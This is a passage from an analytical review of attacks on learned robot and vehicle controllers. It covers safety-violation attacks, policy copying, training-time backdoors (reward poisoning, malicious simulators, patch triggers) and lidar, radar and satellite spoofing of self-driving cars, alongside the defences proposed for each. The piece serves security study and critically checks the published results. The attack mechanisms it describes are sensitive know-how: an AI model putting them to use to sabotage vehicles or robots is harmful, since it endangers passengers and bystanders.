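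The attack works like SVA, but it uses the inferred formula in place of the real one and does not interfere at every step. The attacker tracks the safety margin under the inferred formula and acts only when the current value is at or below the 10th percentile of the last 20. The trigger therefore depends on how small the margin is relative to recent values, not on its absolute size. For example, when a robot crosses open ground towards a distant wall, its margin shrinks at every step, so the attack would begin long before the robot was in danger. Fan and colleagues do not report what share of steps they altered, so it is unknown how much less this attack interferes than one that acts at every step.

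The attack was very effective when the attacker had full knowledge of the policy and dynamics. Violation rates exceeded 90% on PointCircle at a bound of 0.20 and on the swimmer at 0.15, and the share of safe runs on PointGoal fell to 10%. Without an attack, the PointCircle policy succeeded in 96% of runs and the swimmer was safe in 72%, but the PointGoal policy was safe in only 41%. PointCircle therefore provides the best evidence of how a well-trained controller would fare under attack, while PointGoal is weak evidence because its policy was already unsafe in most runs.

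For attackers who know less, the published numbers contradict the text. Fan and colleagues write that their grey-box and black-box versions significantly outperform the random, gradient-based and maximum-cost attacks. Their own table of "attack efficiency", which they define as the average safety cost per episode divided by the perturbation bound, shows something else. These are the values at the largest bound for each system:

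| System | Policy and dynamics known | Only policy known | Only dynamics known | Neither known | Random errors | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| PointGoal | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The black-box attack stays within 0.02 of random errors in all 11 combinations of system and bound. The gradient attack, which uses the real policy, outperforms the black-box attack in six of them.

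The efficiencies also do not match their definition. The white-box attack on PointCircle caused an average cost above 400 at a bound of 0.20, so its efficiency should be above 2,000, not 0.57. Further dividing by the 1,000 steps in an episode would still give at least 2. If the same unknown formula produced every entry, the table may be good enough for comparing attacks on the same system, but it is unclear what the values mean.

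The maximum-cost attack has an efficiency of 0.01 or less throughout, although it beat the black-box SVA in almost all of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons. A sign error may explain the discrepancy. The printed formula has the attacker maximise the *negative* of the estimated cost, which would make the policy safer. If the code contains the same error, beating this baseline is not evidence that an attack is effective.

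On PointCircle, hiding the policy made the attack almost harmless, while hiding the dynamics hardly mattered. On the other two systems, the attacker needed both the policy and the dynamics. But part of this protection came from the attacker's substitute policies, which behaved quite differently from the real ones. Fan and colleagues trained these substitutes in the simulator, using the inferred rule as the safety cost. The real swimmer policy had an average cost of 3.67 per episode, compared with 161.85 for its substitute. On PointGoal, the real policy earned a reward of 22.62 and the substitute 7.13. A better copy might have made the black-box attack much stronger.

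### Copying the policy

Researchers have tried for years to copy control policies by watching them. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) investigated whether limited, passive observation could produce a copy accurate enough to use for planning attacks. In cart-pole experiments, *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) found that the copy could earn the same reward as the original only if the attacker used the same family of training algorithm. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still describes this kind of extraction as limited compared with the theft of image classifiers and similar models.

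Large commercial policies should be harder to copy than a cart-pole controller. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025), which proposes a way for owners to recognise stolen policies, notes that companies often train such policies on huge amounts of private data, sometimes from different robots. Someone who can watch only a few robots may find copying too expensive, and the copy will often perform worse than the original.

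An attacker can use a less accurate copy of the policy than a thief who wants to sell it. The attacker's copy only has to react to false readings in roughly the same way as the original, and how much this matters depends on the attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a simple gradient attack worked well with full knowledge but poorly with a substitute policy, while an attack that also used the history of the run remained effective. The paper measured lost reward, not violations of safety rules.

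The clearest evidence on safety comes from the study of demonstration-guided attacks by Fan and colleagues, whose attacker has no template, no cost signal and no opportunity to query the policy. The attacker has 20 recorded safe runs and a simulator of the same task, and uses them to build three networks:

- A substitute policy, which the attacker trains in the simulator.
- A score, which separates the observations in the recordings from those that the substitute produces. A high score means that the machine has gone somewhere the safe policy does not usually go. The substitute then trains further with this score as its safety cost.
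- A dynamics model, fitted to the recordings, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

During the attack, the attacker searches for a small false reading that would make the substitute choose an action with a high-scoring outcome, then feeds that reading to the real policy.

At a bound of 0.20, the attack raised the average number of steps in violation, out of at most 300, from 1 to 125 on CarCircle and from 0 to 256 on DroneRun, where a drone must stay in a corridor and under a speed limit. The attack did more damage than random errors in 12 of 15 combinations of task and bound. In the other three, random errors did more damage. On DroneRun at a bound of 0.10, for example, random errors caused about 129 steps in violation and the attack caused 66.

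An attacker can also use recordings of a different policy for the same task. Fan and colleagues tested this in 33 combinations of policy pair and bound, and the damage was a median of 1.03 times that caused with the target's own recordings. A company that keeps its logs private is therefore still exposed if anyone else has published safe runs of the same task, which researchers often do to help others train safe controllers.

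In tests on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track, secrecy helped much more against the older maximum-action-difference attack than against the newer demonstration-guided attack. When the attacker could compute gradients of the real policy, each attack drove the robot off the track in all five of its runs. Without that access, the maximum-action-difference attack succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, but the demonstration-guided attack still succeeded in 17 of 19.

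The attacker in these tests could still read and alter everything the policy received. Fan and colleagues did not test the attack with a simulator that differs from the real system. If a mismatch weakens the attack, as seems likely, the owner of an unusual machine has good reason to guard the machine's simulator as carefully as the policy.

### Can the owner spoil the recordings?

Owners who want to share recordings could try to make them useless to an attacker. Fan and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the recorded observations or actions, or by replacing up to half of the runs with random behaviour. On CarCircle, the attack then did between 0.71 and 1.25 times as much damage as before. On DroneRun at the two smaller bounds, it did 2.4 to 25 times more. The damage fell consistently only on DroneCircle, where the altered recordings were also much less useful to honest users. A policy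 trained to imitate them earned a reward of at most 387, compared with 740 for one trained on clean recordings.

*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) changes the policy instead of the recordings. It trains a set of policies that all perform nearly optimally but whose combined behaviour misleads anyone who tries to imitate it. This protects against a thief who wants a working copy, but it may do less against an attacker who only wants to learn where the machine normally goes, because all the policies still have to avoid the same hazards.

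### Rules that are hard to infer

In their STL mining study, Fan and colleagues suggest another defence: writing safety rules that mining algorithms struggle to recover, which might depend on hidden variables, several operating modes or the history of the run. They did not test this defence, and their later work suggests that it would achieve little, because an attacker can do some damage without inferring any rule. When they replaced the learned score with a simple measure of distance from the recorded behaviour, the attack still caused up to 63 steps in violation per run on CarCircle at a bound of 0.10, compared with 97 for the full method and 48 for random errors.

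The proposal also conflicts with a principle of computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued for "open design", in which protection rests on keys or passwords rather than on a secret design. Keys and passwords are easier to guard, and outsiders can review the mechanism without weakening it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. Shostack, in *Friday Star Wars*, quotes the principle and notes that many people dispute its opening sentence, "The design should not be secret."

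Their argument is particularly strong for safety rules. An owner can replace a stolen key, but the position of a wall or the braking distance of a car stays the same after an attacker has learned it. Retraining the policy also protects less than changing a key, because recordings of one policy were useful for attacking another. Withholding the policy is still sensible, since it takes little effort and defeats some attacks. But an owner who relies on it should estimate the violation rate both for an attacker who has the policy and for one who does not.

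Obscure rules would also be harder to check, and the people who check them already find STL difficult. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, whether STL rules would always lead a team of simulated agents to win a game of capture the flag. The participants chose between three answers and were right 45% of the time. They did worst on rules that allowed the team to lose, which mattered most, and were wrong about these more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

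Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of a rule's length or depth of nesting on accuracy. But their longest formula had only 49 symbols, and none of the rules depended on variables that the reader could not see. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees did not significantly improve accuracy. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, in a follow-up paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*.

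Such a rule would also cause problems for the controller. A policy cannot reliably satisfy a rule that depends on something it does not observe, and a rule that depends on the past requires memory, which false readings can corrupt. Defenders who use mining to build safety monitors would face the same obstacle as the attacker.

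## Can the controller be corrupted during training?

Keeping a policy secret does not help if the attacker influenced its training. Researchers have trained policies with backdoors, which make them behave dangerously when a chosen trigger occurs but do their task normally until then. The attacks work in simulation, and two groups have triggered backdoors on real robots. But some of the published backdoors are poorly hidden, and those aimed at STL-guided training depend on false rewards, which an owner can check.

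### Active and passive triggers

*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of trigger. An active trigger is a false reading that does not occur in normal operation. In the paper's experiments it is an acceleration value of 5, which the attacker has to feed to the policy after deployment. A passive trigger is an ordinary state that the machine will reach anyway, such as coming within 0.3 distance units of a hazard. An attacker who uses a passive trigger needs no access to the deployed machine but cannot choose when it fails. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also covers attacks in which another machine, acting as an opponent, sets off the backdoor by taking a particular action.

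The attacker plants the backdoor by changing some of the signals the policy learns from. Jiang and colleagues call an attack strong if the attacker can also replace the policy's actions during training.

| Attack | Changes observations | Changes actions | Changes rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong active | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak active | yes | no | yes |
| Strong passive | no | yes | yes |
| Weak passive | no | no | yes |

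In the passive attack, when the robot enters the zone around a hazard, the attacker subtracts 50 from its reward. Inside the zone, the attacker bases rewards on a reversed formula, which requires the robot to never reach the goal and to eventually break the safety rule. The robot then receives a reward of 50 for a violation.

The initial penalty keeps the robot from seeking out hazards to collect the bonus. If the robot crashes ten steps after entering the zone, the discount factor of 0.99 makes the bonus worth about 45 at the moment of entry, so entering in order to crash loses about 5 points overall. Once the robot is inside, however, it has already received the penalty, and crashing gives the highest return from then on.

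### Results on four simulated tasks

Jiang and colleagues trained STL-guided policies with PPO on four tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated safety problems. Goal and Circle resemble the PointGoal and CarCircle tasks described earlier. In Push, the robot moves a box to a target, and in Button, it has to touch the right button and avoid the wrong one. Training took 10 million steps, and the attacker altered 0.5% to 2% of them. The table gives violation rates over 1,000 runs when 2% of the training steps were altered.

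| Task | Strong active, with trigger | Strong active, no trigger | Weak active, with trigger | Weak active, no trigger | Strong passive | Weak passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 60.0% | 13.0% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 51.4% | 41.2% |
| Circle | 49.6% | 10.6% | 40.8% | 12.2% | 36.8% | 28.8% |
| Push | 97.8% | 26.8% | 48.4% | 24.2% | 99.4% | 83.2% |
| Button | 90.2% | 30.0% | 77.2% | 20.1% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

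The active backdoors clearly worked at this level of interference but sometimes failed with less. When the attacker altered only 0.5% of the steps on Goal, the weak active policy broke the rule in 8.4% of runs with the trigger and 9.0% without it. The training algorithm also matters. With soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of PPO, the violation rates on Circle were between 6.8% and 9.8%, no higher than those of some PPO policies without the trigger.

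The claim that these backdoors are stealthy is weaker. A controller that breaks its safety rule in 10% to 30% of ordinary runs should not pass an acceptance test. The study gives no violation rates for unpoisoned policies, so it is unclear how many of these violations the poisoning caused. In the same group's later SVA experiments, undisturbed policies for PointGoal and CarCircle broke the rule in fewer than 2% of runs, which suggests that the poisoning raised the violation rate considerably.

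The passive backdoors are even less well hidden. As evidence of stealth, Jiang and colleagues show that the goal score stays close to that of a normal policy while the robot is outside the trigger zone. But the robot enters that zone during normal work, and the passive policies then broke the safety rule in 29% to 99% of runs. Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether the reported runs all began beside a hazard. If they did not, anyone who counted collisions would notice the problem.

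A rarer passive trigger would be much harder to find. If the trigger state arises in one run in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. All the sensor readings are true, so the observations contain no foreign pattern. Even a tester who sees the robot hit a wall in an awkward corner could mistake the failure for a gap in its training.

A rare trigger state also makes the attack harder. An attacker who can change only the rewards has to wait for the state to come up in training, and it may come up too rarely for the policy to learn the planted response. But a supplier who runs the whole training process can start as many runs as they like in that state.

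### A backdoor in constrained policies

Constrained reinforcement learning is vulnerable too. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls the entire training process. The attacker first trains a safe policy with a constrained algorithm and an unsafe one with plain PPO, which ignores the safety cost. The attacker then trains the backdoored policy to imitate the safe policy in normal runs and the unsafe one when the trigger is present.

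The trigger is five vases arranged in a cross instead of their usual random positions. Someone who can move objects near the robot can therefore activate the backdoor without tampering with its sensors.

Guo and colleagues tested 45 combinations of task, constrained algorithm and poisoning frequency, running each 100 times with a limit of 25 on the average safety cost. They count a backdoor as effective if the trigger raises the cost above the limit, and as stealthy if the cost stays within the limit without the trigger and the trigger does not lower the reward. Of the 45 backdoors, 40 met both criteria. In one PointGoal case, the trigger raised the average cost from 22.9 to 55.2 and the reward from 21.0 to 24.3.

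Some of the 40 successes are too small to mean much. In one case with a four-legged robot, the cost rose from 21.7 to 25.3, but individual runs varied so widely that the difference could easily be chance.

These backdoors would be hard to catch with a simple acceptance test. Without the trigger, 44 of the 45 backdoored policies met the cost limit, compared with five of the nine clean constrained policies that Guo and colleagues used as a baseline. A buyer who chose policies by their average cost could have rejected a clean policy and accepted a backdoored one.

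### A backdoor on a real robot

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye et al., 2026) studies backdoor attacks on real robots, where an attacker can rarely control every sensor. Its test robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, navigates with a camera and 36 lidar distances. The attacker places a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but leaves the lidar readings correct. Because these readings vary from run to run, the policy receives a different overall observation each time the patch appears, so a backdoor tied to one fixed patch often fails.

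Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on many patches, which an image generator produced during training. They varied the patches' size and brightness and inserted them into the 5% of training steps that most influenced learning. They trained the policy in simulation and tested it on the physical robot.

| Policy | Reached the goal without the patch | Did what the attacker wanted with the patch |
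|---|---|---|
| PPO, unpoisoned | 91.1% | – |
| PPO, backdoored | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| PPO, backdoored with one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| TRPO (a related algorithm), unpoisoned | 93.4% | – |
| TRPO, backdoored | 90.7% | 76.3% |

This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive the move from simulation to hardware, and that normal performance reveals little about it. The exact percentages deserve less weight because Huang and colleagues do not give the number of trials. The 83.5% is not a violation rate, since the attacker's aim was to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop, and stopping is usually harmless. The policies were neither STL-guided nor constrained.

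The study assumes the attacker can alter only a small part of the training data, but its published algorithm also requires control of the training program, because it adds a separate training step that rewards the policy for obeying the patch. The lidar readings stayed correct throughout, so a shield that stopped the robot based on lidar distances would have had accurate data.

### Who could plant a backdoor?

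Suppliers of ready-made policies and companies that train policies for customers are in the best position to corrupt a controller, because they control every training signal and hand over only the finished network. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) work out how such a supplier could design the policy and the trigger together. The policy has to earn nearly the best possible reward to pass testing. Among the policies that do, the supplier picks one that becomes harmful when the machine's dynamics change slightly, for example because someone has put a motor a little out of step.

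Jiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also corrupt training by publishing a simulator that manipulates rewards, actions and observations. But many simulators only return the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that an attacker can succeed without seeing or changing the rewards.

The malicious simulator occasionally shows the policy a trigger, in about 1% of steps on the simulated robot tasks. If the policy responds with the action the attacker wants, training continues normally. If it takes any other action, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. The policy learns to take the attacker's action because the random actions usually lead to poor results, although every reward is correct for what happened.

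On three simulated robot tasks, the trigger worked in 92% to 99% of cases, but it was an artificial extra input that a real machine would not have. Rathbun and colleagues also used camera-based triggers and transferred those policies to two real robots. One accelerated into a collision at a crossing, and the other swerved, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. These hardware tests were demonstrations without a reported success rate.

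Logged data is a risk when an owner retrains a policy on it. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier attack on this kind of training in which a particular velocity can serve as the trigger. An intruder on the training computer could do similar damage. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumed this kind of access and needed to poison fewer than 0.05% of observations, but reached only 21.3% on the TurtleBot3.

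Researchers carried out all of these attacks on their own systems. The studies report no case of a criminal or hostile supplier planting a backdoor in a working machine's control policy. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because investigators could mistake a backdoor for bad training.

### Controlling rewards, simulators and weights

In STL-guided training, anyone with the formula and the recorded trajectory can recompute the reward, so an owner can run the scoring program on a separate computer and compare its results with the rewards the training program used. This would expose a reward of 50 for hitting a hazard, provided the attacker cannot also rewrite the recordings. Jiang and colleagues propose reward monitoring but did not test it. They also suggest comparing observed states with predicted ones, but acknowledge that this cannot detect their weak passive attack,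 which changes only the rewards.

Keeping the reward code under separate control does not stop a malicious simulator like the one Rathbun and colleagues built. They recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code users can inspect, but admit that users can still miss the manipulation. An attacker could disguise it as domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator so that policies cope better with the real world. Users could also replay recorded actions in a second, independent simulator and look for steps where the outcomes differ. This should reveal the substituted actions, but legitimate randomisation would cause false alarms, and none of these studies tried it.

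Digital signatures protect files after someone has approved them. Policy weights are worth signing because an intruder could corrupt a clean policy long after its original training. Huang and colleagues needed only four to five hours on one graphics card to add a backdoor to a finished policy. Signing logs when they are recorded would similarly expose later changes.

But a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored policy too. A provenance record that lists the data, simulator version and reward code behind each policy would help more, because the owner could use it to repeat the training or trace which machines depend on a component that turns out to be malicious. The experiments do not measure how much protection either control gives.

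### Retraining and detection

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the owner also replaces its source, because training with the same simulator or poisoned logs could plant it again. Two earlier defences, BIRD and SHINE, reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the existing policy, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticise both for relying on unusual rewards and computationally intensive retraining. Searching for lost reward could also miss the backdoors in *PNAct*, which mostly raise the reward. Rathbun and colleagues add that such defences need clean training data for comparison, which the user of a malicious simulator does not have.

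Yu and colleagues instead monitor the policy while it runs. Their method records how often the policy normally chooses each action, then flags runs in which the action probabilities drift too far from that pattern. They report better results than earlier defences, but the alarm threshold is set to flag about 5% of clean runs. The method also needs reference statistics from clean behaviour. If the trigger is passive and common, the runs the owner believes are clean may already contain backdoor behaviour.

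The response to an alarm is a bigger concern for physical machines. The method replaces the policy's action with the one most typical at the same time step in earlier runs, regardless of the machine's current position. This may be tolerable in a video game that always starts the same way, but a robot that meets an obstacle at step 200 could receive the action that suited an open floor at step 200 of another run.

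*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats detection as a search for sequences of an opponent's actions that make the policy perform badly. The search can begin from any state. This approach might suit passive triggers if it were adapted to look for safety violations instead of lost reward, because the tester does not need to know what the trigger looks like. It would not distinguish a planted fault from an accidental one, but the owner would have to fix either before using the machine.

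## How exposed are self-driving vehicles?

An attacker without access to a car's software or its training can still aim a laser or a radio signal at its sensors. On a private road, researchers used a laser to make a self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h in one test and stop for a nonexistent wall in another. They also hid a pedestrian from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h, but a human was driving it. They did not attack a commercial robotaxi, which combines several kinds of sensor and is probably harder to fool.

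### Which cars use reinforcement learning?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, trains its driving software with reinforcement learning in a simulator, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). In the car, a separate validation layer checks the trajectories that the learned model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that this layer checks them against physical limits and traffic laws, and that it also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

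Tesla's *Article 39*, which supports an application for regulatory approval in Europe, instead describes the core of FSD (Supervised) as a neural network that learns to imitate safe human driving. The system relies on eight cameras, with satellite positioning and motion sensors for functions such as localisation, and the driver must supervise it throughout. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents AlpaGym, NVIDIA's software for reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. Other developers can use ready-made tools such as this, but AlpaGym's release does not mean that any car on the road uses a policy trained with it.

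No production vehicle is known to use an STL-guided policy, and neither of Waymo's accounts mentions STL. This is weak evidence that none does, because companies publish little about their reward functions, and a traffic law could easily be written as an STL formula. The attacks below show what false readings an STL-guided controller might receive on a road, although they were not tested on one.

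### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker can send pulses that imitate reflections from an object that is not there, or drown out the reflections from a real one. Cao and colleagues attacked lidar-based perception in this way in 2019, but physical tests in the following years were limited to speeds of up to 5 km/h and distances of up to 15 m.

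In a 2025 conference paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended lidar spoofing to vehicle speeds of 60 km/h and distances of 110 m. Their device stands at the roadside, follows the lidar on an approaching vehicle and fires laser pulses at it.

| Test | Lidar | Driver | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Livox Horizon | human | 60 km/h | detector missed the pedestrian 96–100% of the time at 20–70 m |
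| Hide a pedestrian | Hesai AT128 | human | 60 km/h | missed 100% of the time at 40–70 m, but only 50% at 20–30 m |
| Add a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c | human | 60 km/h | about 1,000 false points at 20–30 m |
| Hide an inflatable car | Velodyne VLP-32c | Autoware software | 5 km/h | vehicle hit the inflatable car |
| Add a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c | Autoware software | 15 km/h | vehicle stopped and did not move again during the attack |

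The first result is strong evidence that the laser can fool a perception module at normal city speeds. Without the attack, the same detector found the pedestrian every time at 10–40 m and at least 76% of the time further away. A car needs about 20 m to brake from 60 km/h, even if it reacts instantly, so one that first detects a pedestrian at that distance probably won't stop in time. The pedestrian in the test stood 2 m beside the lane, outside the car's path.

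The second result is weaker than it looks. The AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own pulses, and the researchers designed a new attack to bypass it. But even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at 20–30 m, so the attack had no visible effect there. The attack clearly worked beyond 50 m, where the detector otherwise found the pedestrian every time. A car that detects the pedestrian again at 30 m still has 0.6 seconds to react before it must brake.

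Sato and colleagues think it very likely that the crash with the inflatable car could also happen at high speed. That is plausible, but it combines two separate results. The tests at 60 km/h checked only what the lidar detected, while the vehicle that drove itself was slow and had an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern. They also cite the attack's success against Autoware as a reason to doubt that adding cameras and radar would protect a car enough. But the set-up they describe detected objects with lidar alone, so the crash is weak evidence about cars that also use other sensors.

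Many self-driving cars also use lidar to find their position, by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that, in tests on real ground vehicles, false laser returns caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, in three common localisation algorithms. Such attacks often fail in places with many distinctive features, because the remaining true measurements are enough to determine the position. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made them more effective in cities and indoors by varying the false points over time, but a check against the vehicle's motion sensors detected the attack.

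An attacker can manipulate lidar without a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to manipulate the output of commercial lidars. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a simpler method that uses ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones. Its evidence comes from controlled experiments with real mirrors, tests of the Autoware software and a driving simulator.

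### Cameras and radar

A printed or projected pattern can make a camera-based detector miss an object or misread a sign. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that this is harder on a road than in a single photograph because the attacker usually designs the pattern in advance, while the camera's view of it changes with distance, angle and light. The results also depend on the traffic situation. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous driving scenarios, adversarial patches clearly impaired object detection when an oncoming vehicle passed but had little effect during right turns. Camouflage patterns had the opposite results.

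Commercial systems can behave differently from the research models on which most attacks were developed. daily.dev's *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks Against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a news summary, also covers a separate study of commercial traffic-sign recognition, in which some published attacks reached 100% success against one particular function. Those results did not hold for commercial systems in general. An important reason was that these systems store the locations of signs they have detected. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign may have to keep it hidden during the car's whole approach, since one correct detection could be enough for the system to store it.

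Two papers from 2026 describe attacks on software that turns camera images directly into driving decisions. *AD²* simulates blurred images, ghost objects and coloured stripes, which an attacker might cause with sound, digital manipulation or electromagnetic interference. In *Beyond Crash*, an attacker's vehicle tries to divert the victim onto another route, which means influencing many successive decisions. The physical test used a Donkey Car, a small model car, so it does not show that the attack would work on a full-sized vehicle in traffic.

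Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and many cars use it for automatic emergency braking. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes outdoor spoofing tests on a Lincoln MKZ, a full-sized automated car. The scenarios included emergency braking, lane changes and false signals to the cruise control. These tests are more realistic than most radar research, which often tests only the sensor. In one set of stationary tests, for example, researchers added two false objects to a radar's view of two real cars and tried to hide an object 75 m away.

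A false object also has to appear in the right lane to be dangerous. In *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Zhou and Yan placed false objects in a simulator with average errors of 0.45 m in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle. At 50 m, that angular error shifts an object 2.3 m sideways, enough to move a false car from the middle of one lane into the next.

### Satellite positioning

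A false satellite signal can shift a car's estimated position without hiding or adding any object. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signal first matches the real one, then becomes stronger until the receiver follows it. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a test in which a car with a communication unit drives past a transmitter sending such a signal. The paper cites a standard catalogue of attacks that rates this attack as highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and materials it requires, but potentially very damaging.

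Zhang and colleagues think the effect on self-driving cars is limited, because the attacker can usually control the error only to within metres and the car also checks its position against lidar and motion sensors. However, an attacker can wait for moments when the car relies more on the satellite signal than on its other sensors, a method Shen and colleagues published in 2020. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) argues that research on these attacks has overlooked how the car's own movement affects them.

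*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) adds that a false track can pass the usual consistency filters if it fits the road network and the car's actual movements. To create such a track, the attacker often needs to know the car's location, route and destination. These are difficult to learn for a stranger's car but easier for a shuttle that drives the same route every day.

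### Have there been real attacks?

All of these results come from researchers' own tests, not from malicious attacks on self-driving cars in traffic. Most are laboratory demonstrations on a simulator, a single sensor or a model car. The tests by Sato and colleagues and those on the Lincoln MKZ used full-sized hardware outside the laboratory, but Sato and colleagues had exclusive use of their road.

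As with backdoors, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, especially if a false signal leaves no trace in the car's logs.

Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their device on public roads, though it is expensive and was built for flat, straight roads and a known lidar height. They suggest that an attacker might want to make a robotaxi crash by fooling its sensors because this could damage public trust in the technology, while throwing a rock at it would damage only one car. They informed companies that use lidar before publication, and they acknowledge that robotaxis may have countermeasures.

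### From a false reading to a driving decision

A false reading usually has to pass through several programs before it affects the steering or brakes. Zhang and colleagues trace this path for a fake car that an attacker adds to the lidar data.

| Stage | What weakens the ghost | What lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | the attacker can add only a limited number of points in a narrow part of the view | some detectors recognise a car from very few points |
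| Sensor fusion | the camera shows an empty road | the software trusts lidar more than the camera |
| Tracking | a ghost that appears only once may be discarded as noise | once the ghost has a track, the tracker fills in missing frames |
| Prediction | some software makes no forecast for slow objects | the forecast moves a distant ghost into the car's path |
| Planning | a ghost far from the car's path needs no response | an expected collision triggers hard braking |

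Prediction matters because it can make the car react to a distant ghost, which is easier to create than a close one. A real object close to the car would produce many points, and Zhang and colleagues consider a ghost within 5 m of a modern lidar difficult to achieve. However, a ghost car 35 m ahead might appear to pull out from the kerb. A car travelling at 60 km/h would reach that point in about two seconds, so its planner may brake.

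Researchers know least about the fusion stage. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, only four were tested against a system that combines sensors. The later stages also vary between systems. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths an object's recorded path before forecasting its movement, and uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. An attack that fools the predictor in isolation might therefore never affect the car.

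Small errors can also grow as they pass through a vehicle's software. Zhang and colleagues altered recorded traffic data and found that labelling a car as a motorcycle for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, which left the system with no forecast of the car's movement. In another test, an error of less than 1 m in the vehicle's estimate of its own position made another car appear to be about to accelerate towards it. The researchers selected these examples and inserted the errors by software, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how often an attacker could cause them.

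The ghost wall in the Autoware test faced far fewer checks. It appeared directly ahead, the older lidar registered it, and the set-up had no camera-based detection to check it against. Hiding an object is harder in one respect, because a tracker can tolerate a few missed frames, so the attacker has to suppress the object for longer. In the pedestrian test, the attack almost always succeeded over a 50 m stretch, which the car would have covered in three seconds.

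Waymo's validation layer comes after these stages, and its value against a sensor attack depends on its inputs. Waymo writes that the model's list of objects helps to check trajectories in the car. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, a trajectory straight towards them could pass a check that relies on it. Waymo does not explain in its accounts whether the layer also detects objects independently. The survey excludes end-to-end systems, which go from sensor data to driving decisions in one network and may not have these separate stages.

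### How real attackers differ from simulated ones

The simulated SVA attacker could alter every reading at every step, but only slightly. A roadside attacker typically controls part of one sensor's view for a few seconds, but can make an object disappear completely. The violation rates from those experiments could therefore overstate the risk to cars, because no one outside the car has that much access to its sensor readings, or understate it, because real errors can be far larger.

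A safety rule might require a car to stay more than 2 m from every person it detects. If the nearest person is 20 m away, the robustness value is 18. If an attacker hides that person and the next one is 60 m away, the value jumps to 58. It stays high as the car approaches the hidden person, so a monitor that stops the car when the robustness value is low would not react. The perturbation bounds in the SVA experiments exclude this kind of error, and a policy trained to withstand only small errors has not learned to handle it.

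Adding a ghost obstacle has the opposite effect, because the car may brake hard to keep its safety rule. If the car behind runs into it, a specification that covers only obstacles ahead would not count this as a violation, and the car would still score as having behaved correctly.

SVA requires the policy or a substitute for it, but hiding a pedestrian requires neither, because almost any policy will keep driving if the road appears empty. Keeping the policy secret therefore offers little protection against such an attack.

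## How exposed are robots and drones?

Robots and drones can be fed the same kinds of false signals as cars, and an intruder may also access their sensor data through software. In tests on real robots, false readings made a four-legged robot lose its balance, drove a wheeled robot off its track and made robot arms fail most of their tasks. None of these robots used an STL-guided policy. A software attack on a robot arm, which succeeded in all 200 test runs, is the closest match to the simulated attacker who can rewrite every reading.

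### Where learned policies control machines

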